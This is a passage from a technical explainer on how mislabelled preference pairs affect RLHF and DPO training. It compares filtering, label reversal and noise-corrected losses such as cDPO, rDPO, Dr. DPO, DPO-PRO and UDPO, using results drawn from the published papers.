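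*Two Minds Better Than One* used reinforcement learning instead. The policy won 74.3% of its comparisons when its reward model was trained on unaltered labels, but 48.7% when 30% of those labels were flipped. The second policy also moved further from the starting model, and its score from a simulated annotator declined late in training, a pattern known as overoptimisation. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) also found that overoptimisation was more severe for most reward models when 25% of the labels were noisy. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), even 15% noise lowered scores from a simulated annotator for every training method tested.

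### How much performance flips have cost

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports in its abstract that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Liang and colleagues repeat the figure without saying when it applies. It comes from experiments with a T5 language model of 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. A larger reward model, used as a simulated annotator, labelled pairs of the policy's own responses and later compared the trained policy with the starting one.

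Gao and colleagues corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise flipped each label with the same probability. With stochastic noise, the probability of labeling the better response as preferred depended on the gap between the two scores, so labels were wrong more often when the scores were close. For Gaussian noise, they added a random error to each score before comparing the scores. They adjusted each type to produce noise rates from 5% to 50%.

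Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Losses of 20 to 30 points appeared only above 40% noise, where little signal remained. The factor 1 − 2ε falls from 0.8 to 0.6 between 10% and 20% noise, and from 0.2 to zero between 40% and 50%. The trained policy still beat the starting one more than half the time at 45% noise and fell below half only at 50%. This pattern agrees with the slow and then steep decline that Im and Li later derived, so the 30-point figure is a poor guide to the loss at 10% or 20% noise.

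The three types of noise did similar harm, which seems to conflict with Wu's result for close pairs. A likely explanation is that Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while stochastic and Gaussian noise never make a wrong label more probable than a right one, even on close pairs, so averaging still works.

Liu and colleagues made a newer measurement, though on Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023. They flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset of about 27,000 training pairs and trained the model with DPO. They measured the win rate using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and the rate of unsafe responses using two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard.

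| Training | Win rate | Unsafe, MD-Judge | Unsafe, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO (pretrained model) | 40.2% | 73.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO, no added flips | 44.2% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| DPO, 10% flipped | 45.1% | 60.8% | 17.4% |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 43.2% | 66.3% | 23.9% |
| DPO, 30% flipped | 41.8% | 69.1% | 25.2% |

Flipping 30% of the labels lowered Pythia's win rate by 2.4 points, erasing more than half of the 4.1-point gain from DPO. It also erased about three quarters of the reduction in unsafe responses, according to either classifier. With 10% flipped, two of the three measures were slightly better than with no added flips, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. On the original labels, DPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate far more, from 42.8% to 69.2%, but Liu and colleagues report the flip experiment only for Pythia, so it is unclear how much of that larger gain would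 survive.

### What injected flips reveal about real errors

Researchers who deliberately flip labels know which ones they changed and can keep everything else the same, so their experiments show that wrong labels cause harm and how the harm grows with the noise rate. The results are harder to apply to real annotation errors, partly because "0%" in these experiments means no added flips. If 25% of a dataset's labels were already wrong, flipping another 20% at random would bring the total to 35%. Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF for this reason, citing estimates that 25–30% of its labels are noisy. Errors in the test labels also make the harm look smaller. If 25% of the test labels were wrong at random, a true fall of 10 points in accuracy would be measured as a fall of 5.

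Random flips also differ from most human errors in which labels they affect. They are as likely to reverse the label on the 10 AM appointment as the label on two nearly equal replies, whereas people rarely get the first wrong and often waver over the second. Random flips also don't reproduce biases that annotators share. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Errors that cancelled out would not have shifted the averages so far. Random flips don't represent sincere disagreements either, since an injected flip is wrong by design.

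Real preference labels can harm a reward model even when researchers haven't deliberately flipped any. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength made a reward model worse, and that reversing those pairs' labels improved its results on validation data. The improvement doesn't show how many of the labels were mistakes, because reversing a minority's sincere choices could also bring the model closer to validation labels that mostly reflect the majority.

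A remedy that works on random flips, which resemble stray clicks, may fail on a shared bias. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the type of noise hardly affected how much harm it did, but it determined whether filtering helped. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, flipped labels according to response length, which taught models to prefer shorter replies. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO.

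## Removing suspect pairs

A developer who doubts some labels can leave those pairs out of training. Every pair then has a weight of either 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and training minimises the weighted sum

w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + w_N × loss_N

All-or-nothing weights are optimal even when fractional weights are allowed. Liang and colleagues let each weight take any value between 0 and 1, fixed the total at the number of pairs to keep, and minimized the weighted sum of the losses. Moving weight from a pair with a high loss to one with a low loss always reduces this sum, so the best solution gives the lowest-loss pairs a weight of 1 and all the others 0. This result shows how to filter by loss, but experiments are needed to test whether a high loss, or any other signal, indicates a wrong label.

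### Signals of a wrong label

A reward model's scores can give two reasons to doubt a label. The model may score the rejected reply higher, which contradicts the label, or score the two replies almost equally, which suggests a close call. These signals flag different pairs. If a labeller mistakenly chose the reply that moved the 10 AM appointment to 2 PM, a good reward model would score that reply much lower than the other, so a filter that removes only close calls would keep the pair.

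Gao, Alon and Metzler tested a filter based on confidence. They passed the gap between the two replies' scores through the logistic function and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, which suggests that the filter used only the size of the gap, not which reply the label preferred. The filter did not help against random flips because they were no more common among pairs with similar scores than among other pairs, so the noise rate stayed the same at every threshold.

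The filter did help against stochastic and Gaussian noise, which both affect close calls most. The settings that produced 20% stochastic noise in the summarisation task imply a flip rate of about 39% for pairs with a confidence of 0.6, 18% at 0.8 and 4% at 0.95. A threshold of 0.8 improved the policy at all noise rates on both tasks, although it discarded more than half the pairs. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse. Strengthening the KL penalty or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) generally did not reduce the harm from noise.

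Gao, Alon and Metzler measured confidence with the simulated annotator that defined the correct labels, an advantage developers lack. Dropping every label this annotator contradicted would have removed all the random flips. Their negative result therefore applies to dropping close calls, and a different filter could still work on random flips.

A developer can estimate how reliable the scores are by training an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Suppose the labelled winner's score minus the loser's is −2.1, −1.9, −2.3, −2.0 and −1.8 across five models. These consistently negative gaps suggest that the label is wrong. If the gaps are instead 2.5, −1.8, 0.4, −2.2 and 1.1, their average is zero, but the wide spread suggests that the models have not learned to score this kind of pair reliably. A developer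 might ask a person to check the pair before dropping it. However, models trained on the same labels can share a bias, so every model in the ensemble may score a padded answer above a better one.

The policy's own loss can also be used to detect flipped labels, since it is high when the policy's margin contradicts the label. This relies on the policy learning general patterns before it memorises exceptions. Even early in training, though, the DPO loss separates flipped labels from correct ones poorly. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, and two similar pairs, one labelled correctly and one flipped, both have a true preference of 60%. DPO then settles at 54%, which gives the correct label a probability of 54% and the flipped one 46%. Until the policy is within four percentage points of these values, the correct label may have the higher loss. Liang and colleagues derived this condition and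 designed a different loss partly to relax it.

A related signal is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. Its logarithm is the average negative log-probability per token. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PerpCorrect, which subtracts the log-perplexity of the labelled loser from that of the labelled winner. A high difference suggests the label is wrong, because a model that has learned people's preferences should assign the better reply a higher probability. PerpCorrect therefore first trains a separate model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels. Before this training, the differences for correct and flipped labels overlap completely. Afterwards they form two bell curves that mirror each other around zero, because swapping a pair's labels changes the sign of its difference.

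PerpCorrect then adds the pairs at both extremes to the model's training data, reversing the labels on those with the highest differences. It repeats this with a larger share of the data each round, which moves the curves further apart. Finally, it reverses every label on the suspicious side of the point where the curves cross. In tests with 10% to 40% random flips, the models that Kong and colleagues trained on the corrected data ranked replies more accurately than models trained with rival methods. The mirror-image assumption suits random flips, but it would be less appropriate if labellers made errors mainly on one kind of pair.

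Filtering by length requires no model. A developer can drop pairs in which one reply is much longer than the other, in case labellers judged the replies by length rather than content. This would remove the pair about the gold or silver necklace, whose replies differ greatly in length. The filter can reduce a length bias that every reward model has learned, but it does not identify labelling errors. A long reply may have won because it contained a necessary detail, and the filter would discard that useful pair too.

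### ROPO: alternating training and filtering

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, uses the policy's own loss to filter and repeats the process as the policy improves.

1. Train the policy on the current pairs with a loss that limits the influence of labels it strongly contradicts.
2. Compute the loss on every pair and drop the 20% with the highest losses.
3. For each dropped pair, generate new replies to its prompt with the current policy. Form candidate pairs in which one of the original replies beats a new one, and add the candidate with the lowest loss.
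4. Return to the first step.

The loss in the first step combines the DPO loss with a second term, σ(−h):

a × [−log σ(h) + α × σ(−h)], where a = 4α / (1 + α)²

The constant α sets the balance between the DPO loss and σ(−h), and Liang and colleagues mostly used α = 14. The DPO loss grows without limit as the margin h becomes more negative, but σ(−h) never exceeds 1, so a strongly contradicted label stops gaining influence. At α = 14, the gradient weight is about 0.39 at h = −3, 1.00 at h = 0 and 0.17 at h = 3. In the earlier batch, with ten flips at h = −3 and ninety correct labels at h = 3, the flips would supply about a fifth of the total gradient weight, compared with more than two thirds under DPO.

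On its own, the second term would push the policy towards complete certainty about whichever reply most labels favour. Correct and flipped labels would then have very different losses, but the policy would also treat a real 60/40 split in preferences as unanimous agreement. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to avoid discriminating against minorities in this way.

The ROPO paper measured what each component of the method contributed by training Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, on UltraFeedback with some preference labels randomly flipped. The table gives the win rate against an older OpenAI model.

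| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| New loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| New loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| New loss, filtering and new replies | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Filtering does not appear to be the most effective part in these figures, although Liang and colleagues say it is. With 40% of the labels flipped, the new loss added 3.7 points and filtering another 1.7. New replies helped most when no extra labels were flipped and slightly lowered the win rate when 40% were. The third step assumes that even the worse original reply is better than anything the policy now writes, which becomes less plausible as the policy improves.

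The gains were much larger on Reddit summaries. With 40% of the labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 75.8% of comparisons after ROPO and 49.6% after DPO. ROPO also led by 16 points with no added flips. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors already in the data, though ROPO's different loss and new replies could also explain part of it.

*PLC-DPO* (2026), a later paper proposing a competing method, found that ROPO transferred poorly. It compared several methods with ordinary DPO, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. On UltraFeedback without added flips, ROPO averaged 59.6%, close to the 60.7% of the paper's own method. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, however, ROPO averaged 46.7%, and its worst result was 12.7%. The paper used one fixed recipe for each method, and ROPO might have done better with settings tuned to each dataset. One such setting is the share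 of pairs to drop, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge may be too high or too low when the noise rate is unknown.

### What a filter has to get right

The case for filtering depends on three premises.

1. Pairs that look suspect are wrong more often than the others.
2. Losing a correct pair does less harm than keeping a wrong one.
3. The remaining pairs still represent what the model must learn.

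Experiments with random flips directly support the first premise. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO losses, compared with about 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO losses. But the signal weakens as noise increases. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained a small network to give less weight to doubtful pairs, using scores implied by the policy. With 20% random flips in a summarisation dataset, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flips in a dialogue dataset, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50. A detector that learns from noisy labels may therefore work worst when the data contain the most errors. It also tends to miss biases that labellers share.

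The second premise depends on the filter's precision, the share of dropped pairs that are mislabeled. For example, if 200 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, a filter that drops 200 pairs at 50% precision removes 100 flipped pairs but also removes 100 correct ones. That leaves 100 flipped pairs among 800, so the noise rate falls from 20% to 12.5%.

If the flips are random, removing these pairs helps. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 600 both before filtering (800 − 200) and after (700 − 100), but the smaller dataset has less random scatter. By the earlier (1 − 2ε)² rule, the original dataset is worth 360 error-free pairs and the filtered one is worth 450.

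The same calculation also shows what would happen if the developer reversed the 200 suspect labels instead of dropping the pairs.

| Precision | Noise after dropping | Worth in error-free pairs | Noise after reversing | Worth in error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (chance) | 20% | 288 | 32% | 130 |
| 34% | 16.5% | 359 | 26.4% | 223 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 450 | 20% | 360 |
| 60% | 10% | 512 | 16% | 462 |
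| 80% | 5% | 648 | 8% | 706 |
| 100% | 0% | 800 | 0% | 1,000 |

In this example, dropping the selected pairs beats doing nothing once precision exceeds about 34%. Reversing their labels helps only above 50%, because each mistake turns a correct label into a wrong one, and it beats dropping only above about 70%. These thresholds would change with the noise rate and the number of pairs selected. The calculation also treats all pairs as interchangeable, which is doubtful if the third premise holds.

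### Dropping a pair or reversing its label

Reversing a suspect pair's label keeps the prompt and both replies, so it can turn a harmful pair into a useful one if the detector is reliable. In early studies, reversal improved the trained models, first in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) and later in *RLTHF*.

*PLC-DPO* argues that filtering wastes this information. Its method starts with ordinary DPO, then compares each pair's margin with a running average. If the margin is well above average, the method reinforces the label; if it is well below, the method trains towards the opposite label. Near the average, it pulls the margin towards zero, whereas if the pair were dropped, only the other pairs would affect its margin. In practice, each pair gets a mixture of all three treatments, with less correction when the evidence is weak.

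When the researchers removed reversal from the method, its average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. When they gave doubtful pairs less weight instead of reversing them, the win rate was 53.4%. These results favour reversal, but the experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the researchers reported the four benchmarks on which each component's contribution was clearest. They did not compare reversal with dropping the same pairs.

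Reversing labels can also reinforce the policy's own mistakes. If the policy has learned early on that longer replies are better, it may reverse correct labels that favour shorter ones and then train on those reversals. *PLC-DPO* tries to limit this by delaying corrections until after an initial period of ordinary training. With 20% of labels flipped, the method gave a randomly chosen flipped pair a higher reversal weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time. That is well above chance, but many correct labels still received higher reversal weights than flipped ones.

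### Whether hard but correct pairs help

Filtering out mislabeled pairs can still leave a poor dataset, because it discards useful prompts along with the wrong labels. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the policy loses if the filter drops its mislabeled pair. Filters also tend to remove unusual requests and minority preferences, since a model has seen few similar examples from which to predict the label. On this view, the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict are the most worth keeping.

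Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that very hard pairs hurt a model even if their labels are correct, because the distinctions exceed its capacity. They first checked that difficulty was a stable property by recording, for 300 test pairs, the training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. Four models, each trained ten times on different samples of the data, learned the pairs in much the same order.

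Selective DPO filters pairs by validation loss, the loss on pairs that a model has not trained on, because recording every pair's margin throughout training takes a lot of computation. It splits the data in half, trains a model on each half and measures each model's loss on the other half. It does this three times and averages the losses for each pair. It then keeps the easiest pairs, those with the lowest loss (half of them in the case of UltraFeedback), and trains on them from easy to hard. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results.

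Excluding the hard pairs improved all four 7-to-9-billion-parameter models in the main experiment. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the win rate rose from 12.5% with DPO to 28.9% with Selective DPO for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The DPO figures came from another paper, so some of the difference may reflect training settings. Longer replies also account for part of the gain, since correcting for length reduced it from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral-7B and from 9.8 to 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B.

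Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether wrong labels could explain the harm. On a small, carefully selected dataset, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still declined when training reached those pairs. Most of the hard labels were therefore probably right, but a large minority could have been wrong. If 40% of them were wrong, reversing every hard label would have raised the error rate among those pairs to 60%. They also used a reward model to find and reverse wrong labels in UltraFeedback, which raised the win rate by only 0.6 points for Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Llama-3-8B. Errors that this reward model could recognise were therefore not the main problem, though it may have missed others.

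Their best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. A 7-billion-parameter model benefited less from a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the pairs than from its own. But larger models might also be better at ranking mislabeled pairs as hard. Dropping fewer pairs could then remove most of the errors, and the best share to keep would rise with model size even if capacity played no part.

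Some hard pairs may also have replies that are about equally good, which leaves no correct direction to learn. *PLC-DPO* replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose replies had equal scores. Its method's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so forcing a preference on such pairs seems to hurt performance. The paper criticises Gao, Li and colleagues for discarding useful data but does not compare its method with Selective DPO, so the dispute remains unresolved.

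Relabelling a sample of hard pairs would help to show why removing them can improve a model. If several careful judges agreed with the original labels and a model still improved without those pairs, wrong labels and closely matched responses would be unlikely explanations. A developer would then have reason to set the pairs aside for a larger model instead of deleting them.

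## Correcting the training loss for a known error rate

Filtering requires a signal that identifies which labels are wrong. A developer who knows only the error rate, say one label in five, can instead keep every pair and correct the loss on all of them with the same rule.

The simplest corrections combine two quantities: the DPO loss for the label as given, and the loss the same pair would have with its label reversed. Write L(h) for −log σ(h). Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin h, so the second loss is L(−h). The two differ by exactly the margin:

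L(−h) = L(h) + h

At h = 1, for example, the losses are 0.313 and 1.313.

### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed in 2023, treats each label as only probably right. It gives the stated label a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed label a weight of ε, where ε is the noise rate:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × L(h) + ε × L(−h) = L(h) + εh

With ε = 0.2 and h = 1, this loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513. The gradient weight falls from σ(−h) to σ(−h) − ε, which reaches zero at h = ln 4, about 1.39, where σ(−h) = 0.2 and the policy gives the label a probability of 80%. Past that point the weight is negative and training reduces the margin. No single label, right or wrong, can therefore make the policy certain, which limits the damage from memorising flipped labels.

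However, cDPO doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels on average. When everyone prefers the same reply and 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary DPO settles at an 80% preference for that reply. cDPO also softens every label, which lowers the preference further, to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

### The debiased loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that reverses the shrinkage. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed-label loss instead of adding it, then rescales:

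rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × L(h) − ε × L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(h) − εh / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2 and h = 1 this gives (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020.

The proof that this works takes a few lines. Let h be the margin in favour of the truly preferred reply.

1. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the loss is [(1 − ε)L(h) − εL(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).
2. With probability ε the label is flipped, which swaps L(h) and L(−h), and the loss is [(1 − ε)L(−h) − εL(h)] / (1 − 2ε).
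3. In the average of the two, L(−h) is multiplied by −(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε), which is zero.
4. L(h) is multiplied by [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε). The numerator equals 1 − 2ε, so the factor is one.

The remaining term is L(h), the DPO loss on the clean label. In the example, the corrected loss is −0.020 for a correct label and 1.647 for a flipped one. Their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss without flips.

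The gradients average out in the same way. In the earlier batch of ten flips at h = −3 and ninety correct labels at h = 3, the flips outweigh the correct labels by 9.5 to 4.3 under ordinary DPO, so the batch pushes the policy the wrong way if all the pairs are alike. With ε set to 0.1, rDPO adds 0.125 to every weight, which brings the total weight to 15.5 for the correct labels and 10.8 for the flips. The difference, 4.7, equals the total weight of 100 correct labels under ordinary DPO.

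But rDPO also pushes the model harder toward each flipped label, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on correct labels of similar pairs to outweigh the flips. On a single pair there are no other labels to counter this push, and the loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2 the loss is L(h) − h/3, which is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −10 at a margin of 30. A large model that can tell pairs apart may keep lowering its loss by raising the margin of each label separately, including the flipped ones. The proof concerns the average loss of a fixed policy, so it does not rule out this kind of memorising.

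### Less bias, more scatter

Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. The correction multiplies the standard deviation caused by label flips by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 at a noise rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. For a pair with a margin of 1, flips alone give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of 0.67 at 20% noise and 2.45 at 40%, compared with 0.40 and 0.49 for ordinary DPO.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved a matching bound for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. The error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to

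1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To reach the accuracy of clean data, rDPO therefore needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, the same multiple as simple averaging. The correction restores the strength of the learned preferences, but it can't restore the information that the flips destroyed.

rDPO is most useful when a developer has plenty of data and cares how strong a preference is, for instance to score a serious mistake well below a slightly worse answer. If only the order of the replies matters, ordinary DPO already learns the correct order on average at any uniform noise rate below one half. With few pairs and 40% noise, a biased loss with lower variance could produce a better policy than rDPO.

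The main experiment in *Provably Robust DPO* suited the method well. The task was to train GPT-2-large, a model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the simulated annotator. The researchers selected 10,000 training pairs with a clear difference in score and flipped 40% of the labels at random, so they knew the error rate exactly. After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

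They also corrected the reward model's loss in the same way and then trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The average score was 0.94 with the debiased loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with no correction. Smoothing therefore helped the reward model but hurt DPO on the same task at the same noise rate. This may be because reinforcement learning needs a reward model that ranks replies well, so shrinking its scores uniformly matters less than it does in DPO.

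### What happens when the rate is wrong

The strongest objection to all this is that nobody knows ε for real data, and that it differs from pair to pair. The damage from a wrong guess follows from the flipping formula. If a share p′ of labels favours reply A and the developer assumes a noise rate of e, rDPO settles on a preference of

(p′ − e) / (1 − 2e)

If people truly split 75/25 on a pair and the actual noise rate is 10%, the labels split 70/30. This example shows what a model would learn under each loss from many such labels.

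| Assumed noise rate | Preference learned by cDPO | Preference learned by rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 70% | 70% |
| 10% (correct) | 66% | 75% |
| 20% | 62% | 83% |
| 30% | 58% | 100% |

If the assumed error rate is too low, rDPO removes only part of the shrinkage. If it is too high, rDPO overestimates the majority preference, and at 30% the result no longer reflects the quarter of the population that disagrees. Above 30%, the formula gives a preference above 100%, and the loss keeps increasing the margin without limit. With cDPO, every increase in the assumed rate moves the learned preference further from the true one.

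Error rates that differ between pairs are harder to correct for. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, 10% of all labels were wrong, but among the 1,000 pairs with a padded reply, 80% were wrong. A developer who knew the overall rate would set e to 0.1. rDPO would then raise the effective error rate on the padded pairs from 80% to 87.5%, even though 0.1 is the correct average. The other 9,000 pairs have an error rate of only 2%, so rDPO overcorrects for them.

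### Estimating the rate

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tuned ε as a hyperparameter. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the HH-RLHF dialogue data, compared how often each trained policy ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the labels, and chose 0.1. With that value, rDPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

A tuned value like this does not measure how noisy the labels are. Other researchers' reward models contradict about a quarter of HH-RLHF labels, far more than a tenth. Held-out accuracy is also poorly suited to estimating noise, because it depends on which reply the model ranks higher, while uniform flips mostly change the strength of preferences. If the held-out labels share a bias with the training labels, tuning will favor the setting that best reproduces that bias.

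Relabelling a random sample measures the rate more directly. If a careful expert rejudges 500 pairs and disagrees with 100 of the labels, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a sampling margin of about 3.5 percentage points. But if 40 of those disagreements reflect differences in taste, the real error rate is 12%, and a developer who used 20% would overcorrect. Control pairs with an obvious answer, such as the 10 AM appointment, avoid this problem. They probably underestimate the rate, since labellers make more mistakes on hard pairs, but for rDPO an underestimate is usually safer than an overestimate.

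### Hedging instead of guessing

Other losses avoid assuming a single error rate by using distributionally robust optimisation, which defines a set of distributions close to the observed data and trains the model to do well on the worst of them. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) applied this idea to DPO in a method called Dr. DPO, which measures closeness by KL divergence.

In practice, Dr. DPO replaces the plain average of the losses with a weighted one, in which each pair's weight is proportional to exp(−loss/c) for some constant c. A lower c reduces the weight of high-loss pairs more sharply. At c = 1 the weight is proportional to σ(h), the probability the policy gives to the label. In the batch of 100 pairs, this exactly offsets the extra weight DPO gives to labels the policy contradicts, so the ten flips supply a tenth of the gradient instead of more than two thirds.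 The developer has to choose c instead of specifying a noise rate, and correct labels that the policy has yet to learn lose influence along with the flips.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* also examined poor responses, as distinct from wrong labels. Mixing weaker text into the starting model's training data, with the preference pairs unchanged, lowered the reward that DPO later achieved, a problem that no correction for flipped labels addresses.

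Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that Dr. DPO hedges against changes in the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Developers control the first two, they argue, while uncertainty about what people prefer persists however much data they collect. Their method, DPO-PRO, hedges only against errors in the preference itself. It starts from an estimate q of the share of judges who prefer reply A and considers every share p that satisfies

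(p − q)² ≤ ρ × q × (1 − q)

The constant ρ sets the width of the range. The worst case is always at the end of the range that most contradicts the policy's current preference, so a short formula gives it and training takes almost no extra computation.

For example, with q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the range runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. A policy that favours A trains as if only 56% of judges agreed, and settles at that level. If q is 0.55, the range includes one half and the policy settles on no preference. If q is 0.95, it settles at 88%. DPO-PRO thus treats weak preferences as ties and leaves strong ones mostly intact.

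If a pair has only one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the range shrinks to a point and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. The method therefore needs several votes per pair, or probabilities from a language model or reward model. A developer with single human labels could first replace each 1 with 1 − ε, but that again requires assuming an error rate, ε.

To test it, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preferences, which they mixed with their opposites at rates of 30% and 60%. They measured how often the same reward model scored the policy's response above the dataset's preferred response.

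| Method | No added noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on measures of this kind, but it came last at 30% noise. GPT-4o mini, used as a separate judge, also ranked Dr. DPO and DPO above it at that level. DPO-PRO's advantage at 60% is weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary datasets, because when most labels are wrong, a method that learns less from them will be harmed less.

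In a second test, Llama-3-8B wrote rules for deciding which mothers a health programme in India should telephone. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO fell to 45.0%, while DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Worse labels should not improve a method by 29 points, so chance or the details of training probably account for much of the difference.

### The unbiased losses of 2026

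Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, went back to the noise rate and corrected for it in another way. They asked what margin a policy would learn from flipped labels if its true margin were h, and put that distorted margin into the DPO loss. After dropping a constant, the loss for their method, UDPO, is

−log[(e^h + a) / (e^h + 1)], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

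At ε = 0.2, a is 0.25. Replacing h with a reward model's score gap in the same formula gives a loss for RLHF, called URM.

Up to a constant, the UDPO formula can be rearranged as the negative logarithm of (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h), the probability of the observed label after allowing for flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down this loss in 2024 and called it biased, because its average under flips differs from the clean DPO loss. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased, also correctly, because the policy that minimises it, given enough labels, has the true preferences. With many labels on a pair, UDPO and rDPO are minimised by the same preference, but training approaches it differently, as the gradient weights at ε = 0.2 show.

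| Margin h | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

UDPO gives almost no weight to a label that the policy strongly contradicts, and its loss stays between 0 and ln 4 at this noise rate. Unlike rDPO, it therefore does not keep pushing the policy indefinitely, and it makes flipped labels harder to memorise. But if the policy strongly prefers the wrong response, it will also learn little from correct labels that contradict that preference.

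Wang and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue (HH-RLHF) and Reddit summaries (TL;DR), tuning each method's settings. GPT-5 judged each trained policy against its starting model. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B with no added label flips and with 40% of labels flipped.

| Method | Dialogue, 0% | Dialogue, 40% | Summaries, 0% | Summaries, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
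| cDPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

Smoothing gained almost nothing over DPO, as expected from the algebra. On this model, UDPO beat DPO by about 14 points on average but rDPO by only about one, and Dr. DPO did better than UDPO on heavily corrupted summaries. UDPO's lead over rDPO was wider on Qwen-3-1.7B, where UDPO averaged 79.4%, Dr. DPO 76.6% and rDPO 74.5%. On UltraFeedback, with two 8-billion-parameter models and no added label flips, UDPO beat rDPO by just over two points.

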